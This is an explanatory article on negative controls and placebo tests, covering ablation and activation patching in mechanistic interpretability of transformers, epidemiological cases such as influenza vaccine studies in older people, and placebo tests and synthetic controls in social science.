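# Negative controls and decoy conditions in causal experiments on neural networks

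## Interventions on network components and what their effects can mean

Negative controls and decoy conditions are comparisons that help a researcher judge how much of an experimental effect comes from the cause under study. In a negative control, the claimed cause cannot produce an effect but a suspected bias still can. A decoy is an intervention that resembles the one of interest in stated respects but lacks the property under test. Both are important in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network works in terms of its internal parts. In the field's basic experiment, researchers change one part of a network, run the network on some text, and attribute the change in output to that part's contribution. This inference can be wrong because a network with altered internals may do worse for several reasons, only one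 of which concerns what the altered part had computed.

### The parts that researchers change

Most of these experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. This vector starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer adds to it.

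Each layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention block has several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP processes each position separately, and its individual units are called neurons. Both blocks take the residual stream as input and add their output to it, so the final vector is a sum of contributions. A last matrix turns that sum into logits, a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

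A component is anything in a network that a researcher can change on its own, such as a head, a neuron or a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many activation values, and a researcher can change the activations along it while leaving the rest alone. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that learn many such directions. Their encoder turns an activation vector into a list of coefficients, most of them zero, and their decoder rebuilds an approximation of the vector from the list. Researchers call the learned directions features, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that the field usually uses the word more loosely, for any meaningful piece of information that one can extract from activations.

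### Ablation

The best-known test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* examines how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model is tiny by present standards, with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each, but researchers still use it for this task.

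Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name. The logit difference is unaffected by any component that raises both names' logits equally, such as one that only signals that a name should come next. Such a component can raise the log-probability of "Mary". The log-probability also stops rising once the correct answer is almost certain, so it can miss real contributions.

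Ablating a component means replacing its output with something that should not help with the task. The simplest replacement is zero, but Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy. They suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes what varies across the reference set and keeps what is constant, so the choice of set matters. An average over the Mary-and-John sentences would still carry the information that one name occurs twice, since that is true of all of them. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. That average still carries the information that a name stands at a given place, but not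 which name it is or that it has appeared before.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. The component produced the substitute value itself, but the rest of the network is processing a different input.

Ablation also gives a working definition of a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a task. Researchers ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check whether the model still performs the task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, which retained 87% of the full model's logit difference.

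### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. It works best when the two prompts differ in only one respect. For example, the sentence above can serve as the clean prompt, and changing its second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt whose correct answer is "John".

1. Run the clean prompt and record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be clearly positive.
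2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component. The same difference should now be negative.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but at one component, say head 9 in layer 9 at the last token, overwrite the output with the stored one.
4. Let the later layers compute from the altered residual stream, and record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat for each component of interest, and average over many pairs of prompts.

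Researchers call this direction noising, and it is a form of resample ablation with a carefully chosen substitute. The reverse, denoising, copies outputs from the clean run into the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that noising, like other ablations, tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

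Noising (corrupting a component) and denoising (restoring one) can identify different components. If a task requires two heads to work together, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one repairs nothing. If either head is enough by itself, restoring either one repairs the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other is still enough. Something close to this occurs in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the role. A small drop therefore does not show that a component is unused in normal operation.

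Tests of sufficiency can mislead in a similar way. A late component's clean value reflects all the earlier clean computation that fed into it, so denoising can identify one late neuron as sufficient even when the task depends on several earlier components.

### Rival explanations of an effect

Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2. Researchers usually want to explain this as a content effect, meaning that the head computed information the task needs and the ablation removed it. At least three other explanations are consistent with the same drop.

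A drop in performance after an intervention on a head may come from a disturbance of that size at that place, regardless of what the head computed. Later layers work on the sum in the residual stream, and a normalisation step rescales the whole vector before the logits, so a large change in one contribution alters the weight of all the others. The effect also depends on where the disturbance occurs. In early tests, Wang and colleagues found that performance stayed good after they removed any single MLP except the one in the first layer. That result alone doesn't show whether the first-layer MLP does something specific to indirect objects or whether nearly all later computation depends on it.

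In denoising experiments, general damage can look like successful restoration. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), corrupted activations in all attention heads moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. If −3.55 counts as nothing restored and 3.55 as everything restored, a patch that only removed the preference between the two names would bring the difference to zero and score one half. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive and advise checking each answer's logit separately.

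Another possibility is that the intervention produced activations that do not occur in normal use. The later layers were trained on ordinary activations, so their response to others may have little to do with how the network normally performs the task. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, lists zero ablation as off-distribution by construction.

The last rival explanation is chance, because researchers often test hundreds of components and report the ones with the largest effects. The indirect-object experiment in *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from 576 candidate combinations of head and token position. If none of them had any real effect and the measurement errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest estimate would still lie about three standard errors above zero.

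In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact patching effects for the connections of GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. For a fast approximation commonly used in circuit searches, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They also repeated whole circuit searches on resampled data, across three models and three tasks. On average, two circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Some of this spread may reflect real differences between inputs, and some may come from borderline connections that fall in or out of the circuit by chance. In either case, a component's place at the top of one ranking is weak evidence that it would be at the top of another.

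### Activations outside normal use

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, showed that common interventions regularly push activations off their natural distribution. Simple geometry partly explains why. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius *r*. A patch that combines the horizontal coordinate of one point on the rim with the vertical coordinate of another can land outside the disc, at a distance of *r*√2 from the centre, even though both source points are natural.

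Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods shift language model activations from their natural distribution. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces the activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. The third, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find directions along which swapping activations between two inputs changes the output as expected. All three caused larger shifts than ordinary sampling variation would.

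Such a shift can be harmless. If the next computation multiplies the activation by a matrix *W*, and the unnatural part *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* and nothing downstream changes. The troubling case is a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays silent on natural inputs and becomes active only under the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this happens. It assigns an input to class A when the sum of three hidden units is positive. One of these units computes

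max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄),

which is zero for every natural example of either class. A natural class-B input is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent unit now outputs 0.5 while the other two output zero. The network answers "A", just as the researcher predicted, but it does so entirely through a unit that no natural class-A input ever activates. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. It does no harm to the claim that the added vector can control the output, but it undermines the claim that the network ordinarily decides in this way.

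Some studies check that the altered activations remain close to natural ones, but this may not screen out such cases. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for instance, the interventions kept the length of the activation vectors between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original, about the same range as between ordinary inputs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations can identify misleading successes. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, so that they knew which successful interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than chance at picking out those interventions, because successes that went through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, typical-looking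 changes alter the model's decision, while genuine successes often require larger ones.

How often this happens in unmodified networks is less clear. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into their natural ranges and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of the cases in which single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neuron values was unnatural. The low figure for unmodified models therefore rules out the first kind of hidden pathway on a few simple tasks, but provides almost no evidence about the second.

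### A better replacement value

An earlier paper, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), addresses the problem through the choice of replacement. It distinguishes two ways in which a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input that the network would have used, and only this effect reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the sentence as if it were a different one, or receive contradictory information of a kind that did not occur in training.

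Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant *a*\* that does the least damage:

*a*\* = argmin over *a* of E[ *L*( *M*(*X*, *a*), *M*(*X*) ) ].

Here *M*(*X*) is the normal output on input *X*, *M*(*X*, *a*) is the output with the component fixed at *a*, *L* is a loss that measures the gap between them, and E is the average over the task's inputs. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so deletion is complete for any constant. Li and Janson argue that any extra loss under zero or mean ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

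Judged against optimal ablation, the usual methods greatly overestimate the importance of components. On the indirect-object task, for the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. If Li and Janson are right, most of the loss these methods measure at a typical component is an artefact of the value substituted for its output.

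Optimal ablation is an improvement, but it has limits. Li and Janson acknowledge that it does not remove spoofing entirely, since every available value may convey information to later layers. The constant *a*\* also need not be a value that the component ever takes. And because the search for *a*\* runs over the task's own inputs, the constant can retain whatever those inputs have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names to remove this shared information.

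Even a perfect substitute would leave a more basic difficulty. The method measures an effect for each component, and a researcher who tests hundreds of components will always find some large effects. To interpret them, the researcher also needs to know how large an effect to expect from a component that plays no special part in the task. A control must therefore show how much of the observed change the same procedure would have produced if the target lacked the property that the researcher claims for it.

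## Negative controls and placebo tests in observational science

Laboratory scientists routinely check how much of a result their procedure would have produced anyway. They repeat the experiment without the essential ingredient, inactivate the ingredient first, or look for an effect that the supposed mechanism could not produce. A biologist who thinks a plant extract kills bacteria might also treat some bacteria with the solvent alone. If those bacteria die too, something other than the extract is killing them. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, used this practice as a model for observational studies in epidemiology.

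Epidemiologists particularly need such checks because they usually cannot decide who receives a treatment. People who take a drug may differ from people who don't in their health, income and habits. A confounder, which is a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, can create an association between them even when the exposure has no effect. Researchers can adjust statistically for the confounders they have measured, and negative controls help them detect the others.

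### Control outcomes and control exposures

Let *A* be the exposure, *Y* the outcome and *U* an unmeasured confounder. In a causal diagram, arrows run from *U* to both *A* and *Y*. The researcher wants to know whether there is also an arrow from *A* to *Y*.

A negative control outcome is another variable *N*, with an arrow from *U* but none from *A*. The researcher repeats the main analysis with *N* in place of *Y*. Since *A* does not affect *N*, any association between them must have another source, most likely *U*.

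A negative control exposure is a variable *B* that takes the place of *A* and has an arrow from *U* but no arrow to *Y*. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a handbook chapter on research with health databases, describes a study of whether childhood diseases lead to multiple sclerosis. The researchers also tested three events that they did not believe could cause it: a broken arm, a concussion and a tonsillectomy. Two of the three had a statistically significant association with multiple sclerosis, which suggests that something other than a causal effect was producing associations in the study.

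A valid negative control must satisfy two conditions:

1. The claimed cause has no effect in the control comparison. For a control outcome, this means that *A* does not cause *N*, directly or indirectly. For a control exposure, it means that *B* does not cause *Y*, except possibly through *A*.
2. The control comparison has the same confounders as the main one, as nearly as possible. The common causes of *A* and *N*, or of *B* and *Y*, should match the common causes of *A* and *Y*. Lipsitch and colleagues call this U-comparability.

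A negative control should share the main comparison's confounders but be unaffected by the claimed cause, and it is often hard to find one that meets both requirements. A control that closely resembles the main comparison will probably share its confounders, but the claimed cause may also affect it. A very different control avoids that problem but may not share the bias.

In experiments on neural networks, unlike in observational studies, the researcher chooses which component to alter, so no hidden common cause links the intervention to the outcome. The bias comes instead from side effects such as the size of the disturbance, and a decoy meets the second condition if it has the same side effects. A task that the target should not affect can serve as a control outcome.

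### Influenza vaccination and deaths in older people

Many observational studies found that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die during the influenza season than unvaccinated ones, by about 50% in some estimates. But influenza accounts for less than 10% of deaths in this age group, according to the systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, so even a vaccine that prevented every influenza death could not cut total mortality in half.

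*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) checked for confounding by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people before, during and after influenza seasons. The study followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period. Deaths before the season are a negative control outcome, because the vaccine cannot prevent influenza deaths when the virus is not circulating. The table gives the relative risks (the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people) with 95% confidence intervals.

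| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalisation for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before influenza season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During influenza season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After influenza season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

The apparent benefit was greatest before the flu season, when there should have been none. Without the other two rows, the middle row would look like strong evidence for the vaccine. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get the vaccine. For example, someone in the last weeks of life may not go out for a flu shot. This initial difference in health would also explain why the gap narrows, since it matters less as the months pass.

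Injuries are another control outcome, since an influenza vaccine should not prevent them. In *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)*, Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi (2024) cite a relative risk of 0.83 for injury hospitalisation from Jackson and colleagues' work, which means vaccinated people were about 17% less likely to be hospitalised with an injury.

Adjusting for the diagnoses in patients' medical records, the usual remedy, made the problem worse. When Jackson and colleagues did this, the apparent benefit grew in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, a study from the Canadian province of Manitoba, found the same with two standard methods of adjustment. Two biases were probably working in opposite directions. People with a diagnosed chronic illness may be more likely to get the vaccine, which makes vaccinated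 people look less healthy, while very frail people are less likely to get it. Diagnosis codes capture chronic illness better than frailty, so adjusting for them may remove the first bias without reducing the second.

Dividing the figure for the season by the figure from another period would correct it only if the bias was equally strong in both, and the decline in the table suggests that it was not. Dividing 0.56 by the pre-season figure of 0.39 gives 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. Dividing by the post-season figure instead gives 0.76, which would mean a reduction of 24%. Jackson and colleagues concluded only that the bias before the season was large enough to account for the whole association during it, which does not show that the vaccine had no effect.

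Other researchers defended large estimates by allowing for unmeasured confounders. Patient Care, a medical magazine, reported on a study in which vaccinated people had 48% lower odds of death. When the researchers modelled a hypothetical confounder, a 33% reduction in deaths remained. That result depends on how strong they assumed the confounder to be. It changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.3 (0.67 divided by 0.52), whereas a relative risk of 0.39 before the season implies a bias of about 2.6. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different people and used different measures, but only the pre-season figure is based on observed bias.

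Later studies used the pre-season period to test their adjustments. According to MDedge, a medical news service, a team led by Michael Jackson found that before the influenza season, vaccinated people had a 40% lower risk of pneumonia. That difference essentially disappeared after the team adjusted for frailty and illness. Lisa Jackson, a member of the team, told ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, that the study "did not confirm any benefit of influenza vaccination against pneumonia" in these patients. However, pneumonia has many causes besides influenza, so this is weak evidence about protection against influenza itself.

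Baxter, Ray and Fireman (2010), in *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations in persons aged 50 years*, also found a lower risk among vaccinated people before the season, but the association with hospitalisation for pneumonia and influenza became stronger when the virus arrived. They estimated that vaccination prevented 8.5% of these hospitalisations among people aged 65 and over (confidence interval 3.3% to 13.5%), and they found no significant effect on injuries. The main comparison can therefore contain a real effect even when the control reveals a bias, though here the effect was much smaller than in the uncorrected comparisons.

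### Placebo tests in economics and political science

Economists and political scientists call this kind of check a placebo test. In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe (2024) define it as a test for an association that should be absent if the assumptions of the main analysis hold but might be present if they fail. The name comes from medicine, where some participants in a drug trial receive an inert treatment called a placebo, but placebo tests usually involve no such treatment.

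Eggers and colleagues collected 110 placebo tests from four political science journals and sorted them by whether the researchers had changed the outcome, the treatment or the population. Peisakhin and Rozenas used all three types in a study of Russian television in Ukraine. They found that districts with better reception of Russian news voted more heavily for pro-Russian parties in 2014, but the signal may have been better in places that already leaned towards Russia.

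For a placebo outcome, Peisakhin and Rozenas replaced votes with the share of Russian speakers in each district, which the broadcasts could not have changed. For a placebo treatment, they replaced the news signal with the signal for Russian sports channels, which had no association with pro-Russian voting. For a placebo population, they studied Ukrainians with satellite television, who did not depend on the ground signal. Signal quality had no association with support for Russia in this group either.

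Each test depends on further assumptions. Eggers and colleagues note that sport has influenced politics in other settings, so the sports signal may not be a true placebo. Satellite owners may be richer and more mobile than other viewers, and the original bias may be weaker among them. Eggers and colleagues therefore recommend changing the main analysis only as much as needed to remove the effect of the treatment, while leaving every likely source of error in place.

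The placebo treatment test can give a false alarm if the news and sports signals are correlated, for example because hills block both. If news affects votes, the sports signal will then be associated with votes even when the main analysis is sound. Researchers can avoid this by holding the actual treatment constant when they test the placebo.

Placebo tests can also reveal that a researcher has underestimated how often chance alone produces a large result. Achen and Bartels had argued that shark attacks in New Jersey reduced Woodrow Wilson's 1916 vote in the state's beach counties. They estimated that a difference this large had a probability of about 0.01 of arising by chance. Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis for 593 combinations of coastal state and election year without shark attacks. About 5% should have shown a significant "effect", but 27% did. The original calculation had treated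 the counties as independent, but coastal and inland counties often diverge for reasons unrelated to sharks.

### What a passed or failed control allows a researcher to conclude

Eggers and colleagues say that a placebo test fails when it finds a significant association and passes when it does not. The weight of either result depends on two probabilities. Let *p*₀ be the probability that the test fails when the main analysis is sound, and *p*₁ the probability that it fails when the analysis has the suspected flaw. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the analysis is sound:

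odds after a pass = prior odds × (1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁)

odds after a failure = prior odds × *p*₀ / *p*₁

Suppose the prior odds are even and *p*₀ is 0.05. If the test would detect the flaw 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the analysis is sound from 50% to 83%, and a failure lowers it to 6%. If the test would detect the flaw only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability to only 51%. Many published placebo tests may be closer to the second case. Eggers and colleagues cite Hartman and Hidalgo, who observed that authors tend to present a null result as validation even when the test had very little power.

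Hartman and Hidalgo propose reversing the burden of proof, so that researchers assume the design is flawed until they have evidence that any bias is small. Researchers could then no longer pass a test simply by having too little data. Eggers and colleagues accept this as a reasonable safeguard but point out that an imprecise test provides little information under either convention.

A related mistake is to compare the statistical significance of the main and placebo results instead of comparing the estimates themselves. Suppose the main effect is estimated at 10 and the placebo effect at 6, each with a standard error of 4. Only the main effect is significant at the 5% level, so the design seems to pass the placebo test. But if the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates is 4 with a standard error of 5.7, so the data are consistent with a bias that explains the whole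 result. Gazvoda's *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026) recommends a statistical model that includes both estimates and uses the placebo results to correct the main one.

A negative control that does not share a study's bias cannot detect it, even with more data. Some studies compare people just above and just below a cutoff, such as the test score needed for a scholarship. A common placebo test repeats the comparison at arbitrary scores where nothing changes. The usual worry is that some people manipulate their scores to get over the real cutoff, but nobody has a reason to do that at an arbitrary one. Eggers and colleagues therefore regard such tests as uninformative about this threat, however many cutoffs the researcher tries. If a control shares only some of the study's confounders, a pass is evidence only about those.

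The claimed cause may also affect the control without the researcher's knowledge. Eggers and colleagues discuss a study of whether looser access to assault weapons in neighbouring American states increased killings in Mexico. The study used suicides and accidental deaths as placebo outcomes, but the supply of weapons could plausibly affect those as well. A failed test might then reflect a real effect and lead the researcher to reject a sound analysis. A biased analysis can also pass the test if the unsuspected effect and the bias point in opposite directions and cancel.

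Even a clear failure of a placebo test has to be weighed against other evidence. Eggers and colleagues give the example of an experiment that assigned treatment by coin flip. If the groups are unbalanced, a weighted coin would explain the result better than a fair one, but coins are so hard to weight that bad luck remains the more likely explanation.

### Objections to negative controls and the replies

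Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) give the most detailed critique in *Negative controls*, arguing that negative controls can lack both specificity and sensitivity. An association in the control may come from measurement error or missing data rather than from the confounder the researcher had in mind. The control may also show no association because two biases have cancelled. The influenza studies suggest that opposing biases can occur in practice.

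They also argue that no finite amount of data can prove that the control association is exactly zero, and that even a very small association may not be reassuring. The confounder might affect the main outcome much more strongly than the control outcome, so a trivial bias in the control can accompany a serious one in the main comparison. The reverse can also happen. A researcher who calls a control result "small" therefore needs some idea of how the two biases compare in size.

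Penning de Vries and Groenwold recommend judging each application of negative controls separately rather than abandoning the method. They note that the alternatives, including ordinary statistical adjustment, also have limitations. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, likewise suggest treating a negative control as one piece of evidence among several. They advise researchers to specify in advance which bias they expect, its direction, and what they will count as a null result.

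Specifying controls in advance also limits researchers' freedom to choose convenient ones. A researcher who wants to defend a finding has an incentive to report only the placebo tests that pass, or to adjust a test until it passes. Eggers and colleagues therefore recommend preregistration. They add that designing the placebo test to closely resemble the main analysis also helps, because it leaves researchers fewer choices.

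Bots and colleagues warn that when several negative controls disagree, averaging them can produce an overall estimate of no bias even when individual controls show bias. They suggest ranking the controls beforehand by how well each is likely to meet the assumptions. A separate method uses the spread of estimates from dozens of controls to recalibrate p-values.

Negative controls rarely detect some errors. If a study often misclassifies who received a treatment, its estimates will usually move towards zero. The correct answer for a negative control is already zero, so the control will still pass. Bots and colleagues recommend positive controls, cases with a known effect, for this kind of problem. The same applies to experiments on neural networks, where every negative control will pass if a bug prevents the code from changing any activations.

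The deepest objection is that researchers cannot verify that the control and the main comparison share their confounders, since those confounders are unmeasured. Kummerfeld and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their test applies to controls that have no causal link to either the treatment or the outcome and are connected to them only through the confounder. If a single confounder *U* accounts for every connection between two such controls, *N* and *B*, and the pair *A* and *Y*, then in a linear model

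Cov(*N*, *Y*) × Cov(*B*, *A*) = Cov(*N*, *A*) × Cov(*B*, *Y*).

All four quantities are measurable, so the data can contradict the assumption. Kummerfeld and colleagues use such constraints to check candidate controls in groups of three and discard groups that violate them. However, the test depends on its own assumptions about the causal structure and does not cover other kinds of controls.

Rohde and Hazlett (2023) instead allow for possible imperfections in the placebo. Researchers can often defend a rough comparison of two biases even if they cannot defend the claim that the biases are equal. A rough comparison gives a range of possible effects instead of a single number. In the influenza example, suppose that the bias during the season was between half and all of the pre-season bias on a logarithmic scale. The corrected relative risk would then lie between 0.90 and 1.44, even before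 allowing for sampling error. That range includes a modest benefit but excludes the large reductions that earlier studies had reported.

### Selection, measurement and randomised trials

*Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold et al., 2016) extended the use of negative controls from detecting confounding to detecting two other biases. Selection bias arises when the way people enter a study creates an association. For instance, if a study recruits at a clinic, and both vaccinated people and sick people are more likely to visit, then vaccination and sickness can be related among the participants even if they are unrelated in the wider population. A suitable control outcome would be another condition that brings people to the clinic but that the vaccine cannot affect.

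Measurement bias arises when errors in one variable depend on another. This could have happened in the study of multiple sclerosis if patients searched their memories for childhood events more thoroughly than healthy people did. They would then have reported more broken arms and concussions as well as more childhood diseases. The second condition for a valid control therefore now requires it to share the selection process or the source of measurement error, but it need not share any confounders.

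This extension makes negative controls useful in randomised trials too. Random assignment prevents confounders from influencing who receives the treatment, but it does not prevent selective dropout or biased measurement, and small trials can still have unbalanced groups. *Influenza Vaccination of Healthcare Workers* applies the pre-season check to trials that randomly assigned whole care institutions to vaccinate their staff to protect patients. In one trial, follow-up began 60 days before influenza activity, and more than half of the eventual difference in deaths between the two groups of institutions appeared during those 60 days. Controlling the intervention was therefore not enough to attribute the difference in deaths to the vaccine, and network experiments can go wrong in a similar way.

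Researchers often do not explain why their negative control should detect the bias they are concerned about. In a 2024 review in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, Bots and colleagues examined 184 papers that used negative controls in pharmacoepidemiology, the study of medicines' effects in large populations. They found that 43.5% of the papers did not specify which type of bias they were trying to address. Only 4.3%, or about eight papers, explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether a passed control is evidence against bias in the main comparison.

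### Correcting a bias with two negative controls

Researchers can sometimes use a control outcome and a control exposure together to estimate a bias and remove it. A control outcome *N* is not enough by itself because the confounder may affect *N* and the main outcome *Y* to different degrees. The control exposure *B* lets researchers estimate the ratio of those effects. Since *B* affects neither outcome, any association it has with them at a fixed level of *A* must come from the confounder. If all relationships are linear, researchers can regress *Y* on *A* and *B* to get the coefficients *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>B</sub>, then regress *N* on *A* and *B* to get *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub>. The ratio *y*<sub>B</sub>/*n*<sub>B</sub> measures how much more strongly the confounder affects *Y* than *N*, so the corrected effect of *A* on *Y* is *y*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> × (*y*<sub>B</sub>/*n*<sub>B</sub>).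 For example, if *y*<sub>A</sub> is −5, *n*<sub>A</sub> is −2 and the ratio is 2, the corrected effect is −5 + 4 = −1, and confounding produced four fifths of the original estimate. Versions of the method exist for nonlinear relationships, and *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* adapts it to vaccine research. The correction works only if both controls are valid, and if *B* is only weakly related to the confounder, *n*<sub>B</sub> will be close to zero and small errors in it can completely change the result.

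## Comparing a target with units that were not sampled at random

A researcher who has many negative controls can compare the main result with the distribution of estimates from the controls, in addition to checking each control for a significant association. This reference distribution shows how much results vary when the claimed cause is absent. Fowler and Hall made this comparison using their 593 combinations of state and election year without shark attacks.

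Suppose the main result is larger than 95% of the control results. Concluding that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time requires some random process that treats the unit of interest (the target) and the controls alike. Many studies use no randomization at any stage, so the researcher has to justify the comparison in another way.

### Sampling, assignment and exchangeability

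"Random" can refer to three different things. Take a region with 200 schools, some of which offer extra tutoring.

Random sampling determines which units the researcher observes. If the researcher picks 40 of the 200 schools by lot, so that every set of 40 is equally likely, they can use statistical theory to estimate how far the sample average is likely to be from the average of all 200. They can then draw conclusions about schools they never visited, but random sampling alone does not justify a causal claim. If the tutored schools in the sample have better results, tutored schools in the whole region probably do too, but the reason may be that richer schools buy more tutoring.

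Random assignment determines which units receive the treatment. If a researcher gives tutoring to 20 schools by lot, the tutored and untutored schools differ only by chance at the start. A later difference between them that is too large to be due to chance is evidence that tutoring works in these schools, however the researcher found them. The experiment alone doesn't show whether tutoring would work in other schools.

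Results are exchangeable if, when the treatment has no effect, swapping the labels "treated" and "untreated" would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Suppose that one school bought tutoring on its own initiative, and the researcher finds 19 others with the same size, income level and past results. If the matching has captured everything relevant and tutoring does nothing, each of the 20 schools is equally likely to show the largest improvement, so the tutored school has a 1/20 chance of coming first. Matching only makes exchangeability plausible, whereas random assignment would guarantee it, because the school that sought out tutoring may also have had a more ambitious head teacher.

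More generally, if *k* of *J* controls have a result at least as extreme as the target's, the p-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*J* + 1).

This p-value is the target's rank divided by the number of units. It doesn't require normally distributed results or a large sample, but it is a probability of error only if the results are exchangeable.

### When the data cover the whole population

A researcher who has data on every unit cannot appeal to random sampling. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) discusses studies that use data on all 50 American states. If the question is whether average earnings are higher in states with a high minimum wage, the data contain the exact answer, and the standard error should be zero. Researchers usually report a positive standard error anyway, implicitly treating the 50 states as a random sample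 from an imaginary larger population.

Abadie and colleagues justify the uncertainty differently. Each state *i* would have earnings *Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) with a high minimum wage and *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0) without one, but only one of these potential outcomes occurs. A researcher who wants the average difference therefore lacks half the data, even with all 50 states in the dataset. Design-based uncertainty comes from not knowing what would have happened under a different assignment of the policy.

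If *n*₁ states have the policy, *n*₀ do not, and every assignment with those numbers was equally likely, the variance of the estimated effect is

*S*₁²/*n*₁ + *S*₀²/*n*₀ − *S*<sub>θ</sub>²/*n*.

Here *S*₁² and *S*₀² are the variances of the two potential outcomes across all *n* states, and *S*<sub>θ</sub>² is the variance of the effect itself. Suppose that 20 states have the policy and 30 do not, that both potential outcomes have a standard deviation of $5,000, and that the effect is the same in every state. The standard error is then about $1,440, even though the researcher has observed the entire population and none of the variance comes from sampling.

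Random sampling is therefore not necessary for causal inference. However, the formula depends on random assignment, and states do not set their minimum wages at random. It also assumes that each state could have had a different policy. Abadie and colleagues distinguish causes, which could have been different, from attributes, which are fixed characteristics of a unit. An attribute has no alternative assignment, so a researcher who compares units by their attributes needs some other argument.

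### California's tobacco law

In November 1988, California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the tax on cigarettes by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales in California then fell, but they had already been falling faster there than in the rest of the country. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated what sales would have been without the law.

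They compared California with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states. They chose nonnegative weights that added up to one and made the average resemble California as closely as possible before the law. The best match was about 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut. Its cigarette sales closely tracked California's from 1970 to 1988. From 1989 to 2000, California's sales were almost 20 packs per person per year lower than the synthetic control's, a reduction of about 25%.

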